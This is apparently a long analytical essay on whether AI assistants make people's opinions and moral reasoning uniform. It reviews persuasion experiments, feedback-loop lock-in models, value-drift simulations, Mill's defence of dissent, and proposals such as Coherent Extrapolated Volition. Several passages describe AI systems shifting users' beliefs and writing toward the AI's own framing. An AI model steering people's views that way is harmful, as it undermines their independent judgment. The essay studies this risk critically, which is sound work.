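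The effect may be smaller in ordinary life. *When Stereotypes GTG* (2024), a study of single-word suggestions, points out that paid online participants have less reason than real users to make sure a text says what they mean, so experiments with longer suggestions may exaggerate the AI's influence. The researchers also gave their assistants a side to argue for, whereas most commercial chatbots lean less strongly. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* suggests that a biased model could sway a whole population if enough people used it. For that to happen, the shifts in opinion would have to last and survive conversations with people who disagree, and a survey taken straight after the task can't test either.

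*AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (2024) examined the text more than the writer and found the effect its title describes. People can change how they write without changing what they think. A woman can, for example, describe a family festival in terms that suit a foreign reader and still celebrate it as her grandmother did. But if enough people write this way, the next generation will find fewer descriptions of such traditions in the older terms.

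*How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) separates wording from opinion more carefully. In its main study, 1,501 writers rated their agreement with a political proposition, listed their reasons and wrote a paragraph. An AI wrote another paragraph from one of these responses, and the writers edited it until it reflected their opinion. Then 10,017 readers, who didn't know which paragraphs involved AI, rated them on 29 qualities. The study found that AI assistance distorted how readers saw the writers and their views, even though the writers had approved the text. Public debate could therefore shift towards an AI's way of putting things without people's private opinions changing.

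### How long persuasion lasts

The best evidence of a lasting effect comes from conversations in which an AI argues with people. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) cites a 2024 trial by Thomas Costello and colleagues, in which brief conversations with an AI reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories by 20 per cent on average, and the reduction was still there two months later. It also cites a 2025 trial by Francesco Salvi and colleagues, in which GPT-4 was more persuasive than humans 64.4 per cent of the time when it had basic demographic facts about the other person. That figure doesn't measure how far people's views moved or for how long.

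The conspiracy trial shows that a short conversation can durably change beliefs that people hold strongly. But those beliefs were about facts, so the AI could offer evidence. Someone who gives up a theory about the moon landing because of that evidence may be applying the same standards as before, but applying them better.

Values may be harder to change. *When Stereotypes GTG* cites research on implicit biases, the associations people make without intending to. Showing people examples that contradict a stereotype had a short-term effect, but the underlying attitudes were hard to change meaningfully. The paper contrasts these with weaker attitudes, which people adjust when they see credible new data. If that pattern holds for AI, a chatbot would change someone's view of fracking much sooner than their sense of what they owe their parents. But the longest follow-up among the studies here lasted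 two months, and many people now consult chatbots for years.

### When people's words return as training data

Developers train models on text from the web and on people's reactions to earlier models, so an AI that changes how people write and what they think can also affect later models. About 9 per cent of recent American news articles were partly or wholly AI-generated, according to an estimate in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, so even people who never use a chatbot read some AI-generated text.

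*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) models this loop mathematically. In the model, an AI and a group of people estimate a quantity, such as how many jobs a tax will eliminate. In each round, every person makes a new, slightly inaccurate observation. The AI combines everyone's current beliefs into one estimate and announces it, and each person combines that estimate with their own observations. People treat the AI's estimate as independent evidence, although it is partly based on their own earlier beliefs. They therefore count their own evidence twice and become overconfident, and the AI's next estimate incorporates that overconfidence.

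Let λ₁ be the weight that the AI gives to each person's belief and λ₂ the weight that each person gives to the AI's, where a weight of 1 means trusting the other as much as oneself. Confidence shrinks or grows by λ₂ on its way from the AI to each person and by λ₁ on its way back, and it comes back from N − 1 people at once. One trip round the loop therefore multiplies it by (N − 1)λ₁λ₂. The group locks in a false belief if:

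(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1

Above this threshold, confidence in old evidence grows exponentially while new evidence arrives at a steady rate, so new observations soon have almost no effect on what people believe. At or below it, everyone eventually learns the truth from their own observations. In simulations, the group's belief moved towards the true value when the product was 0.9 but settled on a false value in every run when it was 1.1.

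Qiu and colleagues call the condition relatively weak, because with a hundred people and one AI both weights need only exceed 0.1. But they add that people tend to give each voice less weight as a group grows. If the AI simply averages its users, λ₁ is 1/(N − 1) and the condition becomes λ₂ > 1, so people would have to trust the AI more than themselves. This requirement is much stronger, though some users may meet it. The model also leaves out fact-checking and whatever an AI learns independently of its users, both of which work against lock-in. The group's false belief depends on chance errors in the early observations, so the loop by itself doesn't favour any particular value system.

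In a second simulation, GPT-4.1-Nano played 100 people with opinions taken from a Reddit debating forum. The researchers told these simulated people to consult an authority and specified how much to trust it. The authority, also played by GPT-4.1-Nano, got its views from the group. On each of four topics, opinions converged near one end of the scale. This shows how a language model behaves when told to trust an authority, and people may behave differently.

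The team also studied a year of real conversations from 167,062 users of a website that gave access to ChatGPT. They measured the variety of ideas about morality, politics or religion in users' messages. Over the year, the variety fell in messages to GPT-4 and rose in messages to GPT-3.5-turbo. The trend also turned downwards at each of the three dates when the site switched to a newer version of a model. The switches are informative because most other influences change gradually and wouldn't cause a sudden turn.

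When Qiu and colleagues followed the most active 1 per cent of users individually, all six measures pointed to a loss of variety after the switches, but only two of the results were statistically significant. They describe the evidence as preliminary and say they aren't certain why the drops occurred. What people type is also an imperfect guide to what they believe. If users took their moral questions to another chatbot, the variety on this site would fall without anyone changing their mind.

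### Two paths to uniform norms

Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind model a population in which everyone has a personal AI assistant. A person's values are a point V in a mathematical space. At every step, V moves through random exploration and is pulled towards the average values of the person's social contacts (with strength w_soc), the values that suit the person's circumstances (w_learn), and the assistant's picture of the person's values (α). The assistant updates that picture, M, to follow V at a rate λ.

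In this model, a purely personal assistant doesn't make people more alike. If circumstances stay the same, M catches up with V and the pull disappears. If circumstances keep changing, the assistant keeps pulling its user back toward their past values. With the paper's default settings (α and λ at 0.1, w_learn at 0.05), the user lags twice as far behind events as someone the assistant doesn't influence. This is a kind of value lock-in, though each person is locked into different values.

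Uniform norms arise in two other ways. Imagine a fishing village whose way of life rewards mutual obligation, at +1 on a single scale, and a trading town that rewards independence, at −1. On the first path, villagers and townspeople influence one another. On the second, a developer gives every assistant the same constitution, which the model represents as a fixed point, here the midpoint 0. The effect on the village follows in three steps:

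1. Each assistant now updates towards the constitution as well as towards its user, with strength w_const. It settles on a compromise between them, in which the constitution has a share of w_const / (λ + w_const).
2. Being pulled towards this compromise is the same as being pulled towards the constitution itself with a reduced strength, α_const = α × w_const / (λ + w_const).
3. The village comes to rest where the pull of its circumstances balances the other two: w_learn × (1 − V) = α_const × V + w_soc × 2V. The last term contains 2V because the town, at −V, is that far away.

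Solving for V gives:

V = w_learn / (w_learn + α_const + 2 × w_soc)

The default setting for w_soc is 0.05. If w_const is 0.1, the results are:

| Village and town influence each other | Shared constitution | Where they settle |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | +1 and −1 |
| No | Yes | +0.50 and −0.50 |
| Yes | No | +0.33 and −0.33 |
| Yes | Yes | +0.25 and −0.25 |

The first path doesn't require AI, since neighbours have always influenced each other. It also depends on people listening to those who differ from them. When the team assumed that people ignore anyone whose values are too far from their own, separate clusters could persist in the model.

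The second path works even if no villager ever meets anyone from the town. But it assumes the third premise, because α is the assistant's power to move its user's values. If α were zero, even the strictest constitution would have no effect, and at 0.1 it would still leave the village at +0.33 and the town at −0.33. Forecasting with the model therefore requires an estimate of α from another source.

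Several other assumptions strengthen the second path. One is that every assistant has the same constitution. Another is that α stays the same however alien a user finds that constitution, though in reality a villager might stop consulting an assistant that kept praising independence. A third is that a constitution can be represented as a fixed point, which is a poor description of one with instructions to set out several views.

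The result may look fairer than it is because it assumes that the constitution lies halfway between the two communities. If the constitution instead sits at −1, where the town already is, and the communities have no contact, the same calculation leaves the town at −1 and moves the village from +1 to 0. The townspeople, whose values the developer shares, would notice no change in their own views and might see nothing to complain about.

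The model also shows how the first mechanism, a single answer in place of many sources, could add to the others. In one extension, people learn about their own circumstances partly through the assistant. With the constitution back at the midpoint, if half of that information comes from the assistant, the village settles at +0.29 instead of +0.50. In another, assistants learn from each other's output, and the assistants of two people who have never met grow more alike even if their users don't.

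### Reasons to doubt the premise

The closest precedent is social media recommendation systems. Many researchers expected these to trap users in echo chambers, where they see only views they already hold. Some randomised trials found such effects, but other studies found the opposite, and Qiu and colleagues report that systematic reviews haven't reached a definite conclusion. A plausible feedback loop may therefore turn out to be weak.

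AI can also expose people to views they would otherwise avoid. The people in the conspiracy trial talked to an AI that disagreed with them, and their friends may never have done so at such length. Someone who hears only one side at home and at work might get a wider range of opinion from a chatbot that gives balanced answers, like those Stray's team tested, than from anyone they know. Despite its warnings, Yang's team thinks AI could be an "unprecedented lever" for improving how people reason, although not by default.

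Personalisation may also work against uniformity. *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems* distinguishes belief homogenisation from belief reinforcement, in which a personalised AI hardens the views each user already has. Reinforcement would leave a society divided, like the country of partisan assistants described earlier. The premise that people come to think like the AI they use requires an assistant that moves them towards its own standards.

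People shared sources of information long before they had chatbots. National newspapers, broadcasters and school textbooks gave millions of people the same stories and much the same idea of which experts to believe. This history suggests that a shared source can spread standards as well as facts, which supports the premise. But if opinions have grown more alike since 2022, AI is one possible cause and social media is another. AI's effect also depends on what it replaces. A chatbot could narrow the outlook of someone who used to read four newspapers, but widen it for someone who used to watch one television channel.

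### What a direct test would need

The experiments support the idea that people come to think like the AI they use, for opinions over the length of a writing task and for some factual beliefs over two months. The case that people also adopt the AI's standards of reasoning rests mainly on plausible mechanisms and on models that assume an influence. A direct test would have to vary the standards while keeping the conclusions the same. For example, researchers could randomly assign people to one of two assistants that make similar recommendations on most questions, one reasoning from costs and benefits and the other from duties to particular people. If the two groups later reasoned differently, a change of opinion couldn't explain it.

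The researchers would ask everyone to work through a new problem without AI, such as whether to move an ailing mother into a care home. They would record which considerations people raise, whose word they accept, and whether they can state the other approach in terms its supporters would recognise. They would need to run this test before the trial, after several months of use, and again some time after people had stopped using the AI. A third group would use an ordinary search engine, so that the researchers could see how much people's reasoning changes without AI.

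Such a trial is feasible. Qiu and colleagues suggest a browser extension that alters a chatbot's answers, which would let researchers outside the AI companies assign people at random. The companies could run larger and longer trials. Any trial would need many participants, because the effect may be small. By the usual formula, a trial needs nearly 1,600 people in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a shift of a tenth of a standard deviation.

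To measure influence between people, researchers would also have to assign each school or workplace a single assistant, because if a man's assistant changes how he argues with his sister, she is no longer a clean comparison. They couldn't keep the comparison group from reading AI-written news, so any difference would look smaller than it is. But if two large groups spent a year with assistants that reasoned differently and then approached the care-home question in the same way, the third premise would be hard to defend, even if their opinions on particular issues had changed a lot.

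## Whether uniform thinking is harmful

The fourth premise is that a population that thinks by an AI's standards loses the means to correct those standards. This could be false even if the other three premises are true. If everyone in a country came to approach the care-home question as one chatbot does, thinking alike would do little harm as long as the chatbot's standards were sound or people soon discovered their faults through experience. The premise requires that a monoculture of thought, in which most people reason from the same assumptions and so make the same mistakes, is hard for the people in it to escape.

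### Dissent and truth

In 1859 the philosopher John Stuart Mill, in *On Liberty*, gave four reasons for letting people dispute any opinion:

- A silenced opinion may be true, and those who silence it assume that they can't be wrong.
- A mostly false opinion may contain a part of the truth that the popular opinion leaves out.
- People who never hear a true opinion challenged hold it as a prejudice, without understanding the grounds for it.
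- In time they may forget even what it means, and it stops affecting how they live.

Dissent is likely to correct beliefs because accepted views may be wrong and unpopular ones can be partly true. Even when accepted views are entirely correct, uniform thinking does harm if people hold them as prejudices or lose sight of what they mean.

Mill was mainly attacking governments and intolerant majorities, and a chatbot that leaves out a view silences nobody. But Mill feared open conflict between parts of the truth less than "the quiet suppression of half of it". He also thought people should hear opposing arguments "from persons who actually believe them", not only from their own teachers, who add refutations. A chatbot's balanced summary would fall short of this standard. It might still help, since Mill wanted teachers to find a substitute for real opponents, such as Socratic questioning, once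 a dispute had died out, and an AI that argued a case in earnest could be such a substitute.

Mill argued that even if only experts need to be able to answer objections, they can't do so unless somebody is free to state those objections in their most persuasive form.

### Experiments in living

The chapter on individuality in *On Liberty* is more about the good life than about true opinions. Mill argued that people differ in what makes them flourish, much as their feet differ in shape, so no single way of life suits everyone. He also argued that people develop judgment and self-control by using them, and that someone who lets others choose their plan of life needs only the "ape-like" faculty of imitation. On this view, a woman who lets a chatbot make all her decisions loses practice in judgment and self-control, even if every decision is a good one.

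"Experiments of living" also produce knowledge, because other people can see how an unusual life turns out before trying it themselves. Mill expected few such experiments to improve on established customs, but thought society would stagnate without them.

The historical evidence for this is poor. Mill credited Europe's progress to its variety and contrasted it with a China that had supposedly stood still for thousands of years, a picture of China that historians no longer accept. Mill also came close to stating the fourth premise when he wrote that mankind "speedily become unable to conceive diversity" after a while without seeing any. He offered little support for this psychological claim.

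### Eleven advisers

Later writers used mathematics to make parts of the argument about truth more exact. If eleven advisers answer a yes-or-no question, each is right 70 per cent of the time, and their mistakes are independent, the majority will be right about 92 per cent of the time. By the Condorcet jury theorem, this figure approaches 100 per cent as the number of advisers grows. Eleven copies of one adviser always give the same answer, so their majority is still right only 70 per cent of the time.

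| | Eleven independent advisers | Eleven copies of one adviser |
|---|---|---|
| The majority is right | 92% | 70% |
| All eleven are wrong | less than 0.0002% | 30% |

The second row matters more for the fourth premise, because when all eleven advisers are wrong, nobody in the group has the answer the others need. Independent advisers are almost never all wrong at once.

Accuracy matters too, however. One adviser who is right 95 per cent of the time beats a majority vote of eleven independent advisers who are each right 70 per cent of the time. Real advisers have also read many of the same books. If all eleven repeat a shared source on half of the questions and think independently about the rest, the majority is right only 81 per cent of the time. If each adviser is right just 40 per cent of the time, a majority of eleven independent ones is right 25 per cent of the time, while eleven copies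 of one adviser would be right 40 per cent of the time. Independent votes help only when people are more often right than wrong, and on many moral questions nobody can show that they are.

### Agreeing too soon

Unlike advisers who vote once, researchers hold beliefs that determine what evidence they collect next. The philosopher Kevin Zollman studied this with a model that *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, O'Connor and Bruner, 2016) illustrates with a group of clinicians. An old drug works half the time. A new one is slightly better, but the clinicians know only that it is either slightly better or slightly worse. In each round, every clinician gives a batch of patients the drug they think is better, then updates their belief using their own results and those of any colleagues they are in touch with. Only patients on the new drug supply useful evidence, so if a run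 of bad luck persuades every clinician to abandon it, they will never find out that it was better.

Zollman compared groups in which everyone saw everyone's results with groups arranged in a ring, where each clinician saw results from only two neighbours. The fully connected groups agreed faster but settled on the worse drug more often, because an unlucky run of results reached everybody at once. In a ring, a few clinicians were more likely to keep trying the new drug until better results came in. Stubborn clinicians had a similar effect. But when Zollman made clinicians very stubborn and also poorly connected, many groups still disagreed after 10,000 rounds. Zollman concluded that a group needs *transient* diversity, which lasts long enough to test the alternatives and then gives way to agreement.

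Rosenstock and colleagues found that limited contact had a substantial advantage only when the problem was hard, with few researchers, little data and nearly equal options. Zollman had set the new drug's success rate at 50.1 per cent. With six clinicians and 1,000 patients each per round, the ring's advantage shrank to about two percentage points at a success rate of 51 per cent and effectively disappeared at 53 per cent. They call reducing contact "a robustly poor recommendation", but they accept that transient diversity helps in a wide range of models, which is a reason to keep rival views alive for a time.

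Zollman's real-life example was the stomach ulcer. In 1954 the gastroenterologist Eddy Palmer examined samples from more than 1,000 patients and found no bacteria living in the stomach, partly because the stain Palmer used shows the relevant species poorly. For decades most researchers studied stomach acid instead. Robin Warren and Barry Marshall then identified a bacterium as the main cause, and won a Nobel Prize for it in 2005. However, Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann (2021), in *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease*, argue that researchers had abandoned the bacterial explanation before Palmer's study appeared. So the case shows that a whole field can share a mistake and recover from it, but it is weak evidence that one widely read study caused the mistake. Patients' ulcers kept returning after treatment for acid, and doctors could see this whatever they assumed about the cause.

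*Social Connection Induces Cultural Contraction* (2018) provides broader evidence from biomedicine. It compares communities of scientists who had published claims about how particular drugs affect particular genes. Claims from centralised communities were much less likely to hold up in later experiments, because the original experiments were not independent.

Other models suggest when uniformity does the most damage. *Conformity in Scientific Networks* (2018) found that a desire to conform generally makes people less likely to choose the better action, with exceptions such as when copying others is the only way to learn what they know. *Learning, Diversity and Adaptation in Changing Environments* (2023) found that close-knit groups with weak links between them adapt to change better than a population with only strong links. In experiments on groups of AI agents, *Collective Intelligence or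 Collective Error?* (2026) found that concentrating influence in a few agents could help or harm, depending on whether those agents were competent.

### Diversity and ability

In 2004 Lu Hong and Scott Page proved a theorem that people often sum up as "diversity trumps ability". In their model, problem solvers take turns improving a solution, and each gets stuck at certain points. They all agree on which solutions are better, and for any solution short of the best, at least one type of solver can improve it. One type is the best on average, but even this type sometimes gets stuck. They showed that, if the population is large enough, a large enough random group will do better than an equally large group of the best individuals.

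The proof compares a big random group with the top performers from a very large population. The random group will contain every type of solver, so somebody can always make the next improvement. The top performers are all copies of the single best type, so they all get stuck in the same places.

The mathematician Abigail Thompson argued in 2014 that the theorem is trivial and that people had misused it. The "high-ability" group loses because it consists of clones, so the result doesn't apply to a team of experts who differ from each other. This is a good objection to using the theorem as advice on hiring or admissions. But a million people who consult one chatbot can fairly be described as clones, so the theorem does apply to them. It shows only that asking the same adviser again won't help when the adviser is stuck. The theorem also assumes that everyone agrees on which solutions are better,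 which is what people with different values disagree about.

### One system built from many

In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) defend uniformity more directly. They mainly discuss hiring, and compare a monoculture, where all firms rank candidates using the same algorithm, to a polyculture, where each firm uses a different one. They examine objections about exclusion, agency and information.

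**Exclusion.** Critics fear that if every employer uses the same algorithm, a person it ranks badly will be rejected everywhere. Hedden and Raghavan reply that the number of jobs is the same either way, so the number of people without one is too. When firms share an algorithm (a monoculture), the runner-up at one firm gets the job at the next, whereas when they use different algorithms (a polyculture), someone can come second on every list and get no job because each firm ranks a different person first. With three candidates, two jobs and random rankings, each candidate has a one-in-three chance of missing out under both systems. Which system is more likely to exclude a whole social group depends on how biased the available algorithms are. Bias may be easier to detect when there is only one algorithm to check.

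**Agency.** A single algorithm might leave rejected candidates with no way to improve their prospects and tempt everyone to game the one test that matters. Hedden and Raghavan answer that a decent algorithm would take account of new skills, and that a polyculture favours people who can afford to send more applications. An average of many scores would also be hard to game. They conclude that agency doesn't clearly favour either system.

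Hedden and Raghavan take most seriously the objection that uniformity reduces information. Separate algorithms can spot different good candidates and try out a wider range of options. Hedden and Raghavan prove a version of this for people who repeatedly choose whichever of two options has the better record so far. Over a long enough period, several groups that don't share results with each other are more likely than one group that shares everything to produce the evidence that identifies the better option.

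Their main answer is the ensemble, a single system that combines the estimates of many. They simulated a market with 1,000 candidates, in which each firm's estimate of a candidate was the true quality plus a random error. Firms using the ensemble hired the best people, those using separate algorithms came close behind, and those sharing a single ordinary algorithm did worst. The ensemble did best because errors cancel when estimates are combined. If ten independent estimates each have a typical error of 0.5, their average has a typical error of about 0.16, and in an ensemble every firm can use that average. Similarly, if everybody followed the majority verdict of the eleven advisers, they would all give the same answer and be right 92 per cent of the time. Uniform answers can therefore be accurate, provided that the inputs vary.

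Hedden and Raghavan add that real algorithms make many of the same mistakes, so a polyculture's advantage is smaller than the models suggest. Firms also have a reason to look for good candidates their competitors missed. But they concede that an ensemble may be impractical, because someone still has to produce all the separate estimates.

### Whether this applies to values

The reply about exclusion works only if the number of jobs is fixed. Hedden and Raghavan acknowledge that it fails for film awards, where every jury could choose the same actor. Values are more like awards. If every chatbot treats duty to parents as a feeling of guilt, nothing guarantees that people will hear elsewhere that it is a real duty. Firms also have an incentive to look for overlooked candidates, who may be good employees, while people may have little incentive to look for overlooked duties, which could only add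 to their obligations.

An ensemble also loses the independence it relies on when its members learn from its output. Suppose the eleven advisers start consulting their own majority verdict before they answer. Within a few rounds they may be little better than copies of one another, and combining their answers will no longer help. An AI trained on what people write is in a similar position once those people have learned from earlier models, as in the feedback loop that Qiu and colleagues described. A monoculture could avoid this only by protecting sources of opinion outside itself.

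The assumption that there is a right answer is the hardest part of the argument to defend. Averaging works because the estimates scatter around a true value. Suppose one adviser weighs the mother's safety against her son's stress, and another asks what the son owes her. If both considerations matter in their own right, as a pluralist believes, the disagreement is not random error, and there may be no true value for the average to approach. For a relativist, uniformity would do harm mainly through its effect on people's lives, the kind of harm Mill describes in his chapter on individuality.

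Someone who believes that moral questions have right answers can accept much more of Hedden and Raghavan's case. But a problem remains, because moral advice can't be checked as clearly as a hiring decision. A firm eventually learns whether its new employee is any good, whereas people judge how a moral decision turned out by the standards they already hold. A society that measures care homes by residents' reported well-being might try a hundred kinds of home, learn which makes residents happiest, and never record that it had neglected a duty.

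Uniform values can still fail in ways that their own supporters notice. Germany's foresters valued timber, and their declining forests eventually produced less of it. Many moral disputes also depend partly on facts, and the usual arguments about evidence apply to those facts. The fourth premise is therefore less plausible for a value system with measurable aims than for one that has redefined what counts as success.

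### How many outlooks are enough

Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* tries to estimate how much moral diversity is best. It models a future in which AI abilities have grown explosively and a limited number of "powerholders" decide how to use the resources of space. Most are "easygoers", who care little about distant galaxies. A few are "bodhisattvas", who want to use those galaxies as the correct morality recommends. Others are "rivals", who want them for something incompatible. The bodhisattvas and rivals divide the distant resources between them, and the larger the bodhisattvas' share, the better the future.

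If p is the proportion of people who are bodhisattvas, q the proportion who are rivals and N the number of powerholders, these assumptions give:

expected share = p / (p + q) × [1 − (1 − p − q)^N]

The part in square brackets is the chance that the group contains at least one person of either kind. The fraction before it is the chance that any such person is a bodhisattva. With p and q both at 1 in 10,000, one of the essay's examples, the results are:

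| Powerholders | Expected share of the possible value |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 9% |
| 10,000 | 43% |
| 1,000,000 | 50% |

More people help at first because each is another chance of finding a bodhisattva. After that, extra people hardly change the result.

The essay adds three considerations. Powerholders might jointly fund something that each values only slightly. If each values it at a fraction m of their favourite private project, the deal benefits them only if there are at least 1/m of them. They might also reflect better among equals who disagree with them, though according to the essay, most of this benefit would probably come from the first 10 to 100 people. But a larger group is more likely to include a "destroyer" who could ruin everything. If one person in a million is a destroyer, a million powerholders have a 63 per cent chance of including one. Overall, the essay puts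 the best number of powerholders between about 10,000 and a million.

The essay acknowledges that these figures depend on guesses, such as the proportion of bodhisattvas, which it puts anywhere from one in four to one in a million. It defines "correct" morality as the one its author would endorse on reflection, and it assumes that value rises in proportion to resources. It also leaves out fairness, and its author suspects that the best number is higher than the one the models produce.

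The overall pattern of the result is more useful than the numbers. A society could lose much of its moral variety with little harm, but losing nearly all of it would be very harmful. The model assumes that powerholders differ from each other as much as two people picked at random, so a million people who had all learned their ethics from one assistant might count as only a few.

### Cruel views, common ground and progress

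Protecting moral diversity can also mean protecting cruel views. *The Intrinsic Value of Diversity* (2026), a blog post by the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, describes a draft paper in which Olivia Bailey and Thi Nguyen defend moral diversity, though they don't extend that defense to Nazis. They argue that a society achieves more when its members care intensely about different things, such as curing cancer or helping the homeless. They also think a few unusual moral views turn out to be advances, as early opposition to slavery did. But a general rule protecting unusual views, which would have helped the abolitionists, would also protect people who defend slavery today.

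Mill responded by treating opinions and actions differently. A newspaper may print that corn dealers starve the poor, but the law may punish someone who says so to an angry mob outside a dealer's house. A society can likewise forbid slavery while keeping the old arguments for it in its libraries, although some readers will find those arguments convincing. Mill admitted that free discussion often makes partisans more extreme, but he expected calmer bystanders to benefit. The fourth premise doesn't require preserving every view, however. A population can correct its standards if it has access to some serious alternatives, which need not include cruel ones.

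A society also needs common ground, partly because people can't correct each other without it. Jurors who disagreed about what counts as evidence would never settle a case. When the man's aunt tells him what the chatbot left out, he accepts it only because he already half recognises that he owes his mother something. Too little overlap therefore prevents correction, just as too little difference does. But an AI could also teach everyone the same standards of evidence at once, so common ground is safe only if people can reconsider it.

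Uniformity is not a harm in itself, since moral progress consists partly of agreement. Almost everyone now condemns slavery, and more disagreement about it would not be an improvement. Mill expected the number of undisputed truths to grow, and thought that human well-being could almost be measured by it. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* observes that people with very different worldviews already agree on the value of health, wealth and autonomy, although it doubts that this shows their values will converge. Whether ideal reasoners would converge is a separate question.

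### Where agreement comes from

Mill thought unity of opinion undesirable unless it came from "the fullest and freest comparison of opposite opinions". The example of the eleven advisers shows why it matters how agreement arises. Suppose yes and no seem equally likely beforehand, and all eleven advisers say yes. The odds that they are right are about 11,000 to 1 if they are independent, but only 7 to 3, the same as for one adviser, if they are copies. An observer who saw only the eleven matching answers couldn't tell which odds to use.

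Agreement that slavery is wrong developed from several arguments. Religious campaigners, political radicals and people who had escaped from slavery attacked it for different reasons, against opponents who defended it at length. If one of their arguments proved faulty, the others would remain. A population that condemned slavery only because its chatbot did would hold the same belief, but could lose it if the chatbot's system prompt changed.

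Most people get even their best-founded beliefs, such as germ theory, from a shared source. A chatbot can likewise pass on the results of a long and open argument without harming its users. But their agreement adds nothing to the evidence, however many of them there are. That agreement becomes a problem if people treat it as independent confirmation and stop looking for mistakes.

To tell the two kinds of agreement apart, researchers could check whether opinions change when a developer changes the model. A survey of opinions alone would not be enough. The fourth premise is most plausible where opinions do follow the model, bad results are hard to recognise, and no influential group still reasons differently. Beliefs about what people owe their parents could meet all three conditions much more easily than beliefs about the cause of stomach ulcers, because doctors can see when patients don't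 recover, while the results of a mistaken view of duty are harder to recognise.

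## Whether alignment needs one account of the good

The argument about epistemic capture assumes that whoever aligns an AI has to give it one value system. Several proposals are meant to avoid this. An AI could work out what people would agree on after long reflection, follow its user's intentions, or keep to principles that people with different values would all accept as fair. Some critics would stop looking for agreement and ask how AI can help people live with their disagreements. Each proposal leaves the developer with fewer choices to make about values, but each still needs its own standard, such as a definition of reflection or fairness.

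### What people would want if they knew more

Suppose Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) uses this example to separate Fred's decision (box A) from his volition (box B). Someone who wants to help Fred should follow his volition.

Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) extends this idea to everyone alive. A very advanced AI would predict what people would want if they "knew more, thought faster", were closer to the people they wish they were, and had grown up together for longer. It would then act where these predicted wishes agree.

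When the AI measures agreement, it gives more weight to wishes that people hold strongly, and less to wishes that contradict their other wishes or that it can't predict reliably. A weak, confused preference of 60 per cent of humanity might therefore lose to a strong, clear preference of 10 per cent. Yudkowsky expects people's predicted wishes to conflict less than their current ones, because many disputes rest on factual errors, poor reasoning or impulses that people would rather not have. Hatreds also tend to cancel out because enemies want opposite things, while the wishes of people who care about everyone add up.

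The proposal is largely an attempt to stop programmers from imposing their own morality. Yudkowsky imagines terrorists who are building a powerful AI and sincerely want to avoid a moral mistake, asks what advice they should get, and resolves to follow the same advice. The text describes several safeguards:

- It should be easier for people's predicted wishes to stop something than to bring it about. If our distant future selves would value cheesecake for reasons we can't understand, the AI might stop people from destroying cheesecakes, but it shouldn't fill the world with them.
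- If people's wishes are too chaotic to predict, the AI must not guess. It should shut down safely, and everyone should be able to see that it has failed.
- CEV is only a starting point. The AI first asks what procedure people would want in its place, which might not involve an AI at all.
- A "Last Judge", chosen for tolerance, might look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no.
- If the first definition fails, the programmers may try perhaps two more. They can't keep redefining people's wishes until they like the result.

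In a passage added two days after the original draft, Yudkowsky worries that the first safeguard could make the programmers' initial design too hard to replace, and he downgrades it to a possible part of the starting procedure.

Minorities therefore have no guaranteed protection. If 80 per cent of people turned out to be selfish even after extrapolation, they might vote to exclude the other 20 per cent, which Yudkowsky calls "a real possibility". A programmer who wrote a bill of rights to prevent this would be deciding for everybody, and Yudkowsky expects that he would get at least three rights out of ten wrong. The programmers may switch the AI off before it takes irrevocable control, but they may not steer it.

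Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account, calls CEV far too difficult for a first attempt at advanced AI. It also adds a check against a selfish majority. The AI would separately predict the wishes of the people who contributed to the project and use them to approve or reject the result for humanity as a whole, giving the contributors a veto that nobody else has. If the result was rejected, the AI would try again without the parts of people's predicted wishes that would ignore everyone else if given unchecked power.

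Somebody also has to decide whose wishes to include. A commenter on Arbital lists some options: every living person equally, every creature whose wishes an AI could extrapolate, everyone who has ever lived, or people in proportion to their present influence. Arbital's answer is that living people are the simplest group to agree on, and that if they would, on reflection, want to include animals or the dead, the AI will find this out. But this gives living humans the power to decide whether anyone else counts, which is itself a moral position.

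CEV thus brings back a single standard at a higher level, as Yudkowsky accepts: "The decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision." Choosing this standard matters less than choosing a moral code directly, because the procedure can replace itself. But the replacement depends on the AI's first predictions, so an error in how it extrapolates people's wishes could also affect its judgment of how to correct that error.

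Yudkowsky thinks the AI shouldn't argue with people or even show them its reasoning, because they should develop their own philosophies. People wouldn't learn to think by the AI's standards if it never shared them. But they also couldn't examine its reasons for anything it did, so they couldn't contest them.

### The axiom of rational convergence

In *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome...*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) argue that CEV and much other work on alignment rest on an "Axiom of Rational Convergence", the assumption that rational people with enough time, information and freedom from bias would end up with the same ethics. The team, most of whom work at Google DeepMind but write in a personal capacity, compare the axiom to Euclid's assumption about parallel lines, which mathematicians can replace to get a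 different geometry that is just as consistent. They think researchers can likewise drop the axiom and still have a workable theory of AI safety.

Their main evidence is that some moral disagreements persist however much education, information and time people have. They add that communities differ over what makes an argument convincing. Some rely on repeatable experiments, and others on deduction, sacred texts, the wisdom of elders or communal discussion. This is a problem for CEV because someone has to decide what counts as knowing more. In a community that settles moral questions by scripture, knowing more might mean having studied more scripture.

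It isn't clear that Yudkowsky assumes the axiom, though. In the 2004 text, he calls a single unifying moral theory "quite unlikely" and allows that humanity may want nothing coherent. A commenter on the forum version of Leibo's essay objects that CEV acts where people's values already agree and doesn't impose agreement. One of the essay's authors replies that somebody has to measure the agreement using the concepts of a particular culture, and that people from another culture couldn't tell the result from imposed agreement. The author grants that this objection applies to any practical version of CEV, not to the abstract idea.

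So CEV can still be used if the axiom is false, but it would decide fewer things. Arbital suggests that it would protect people from being killed by a hostile AI but let them choose their own pizza toppings. *The goal should be to cause the future to be great*, a forum discussion, similarly predicts that people will converge on whether slavery is wrong but less on which ice cream they prefer. Hard cases, such as assisted dying, lie between these. Today's disagreements are weak evidence about whether people would converge on the hard cases, because nobody has observed people who had thought for a thousand years.

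### Living with disagreement

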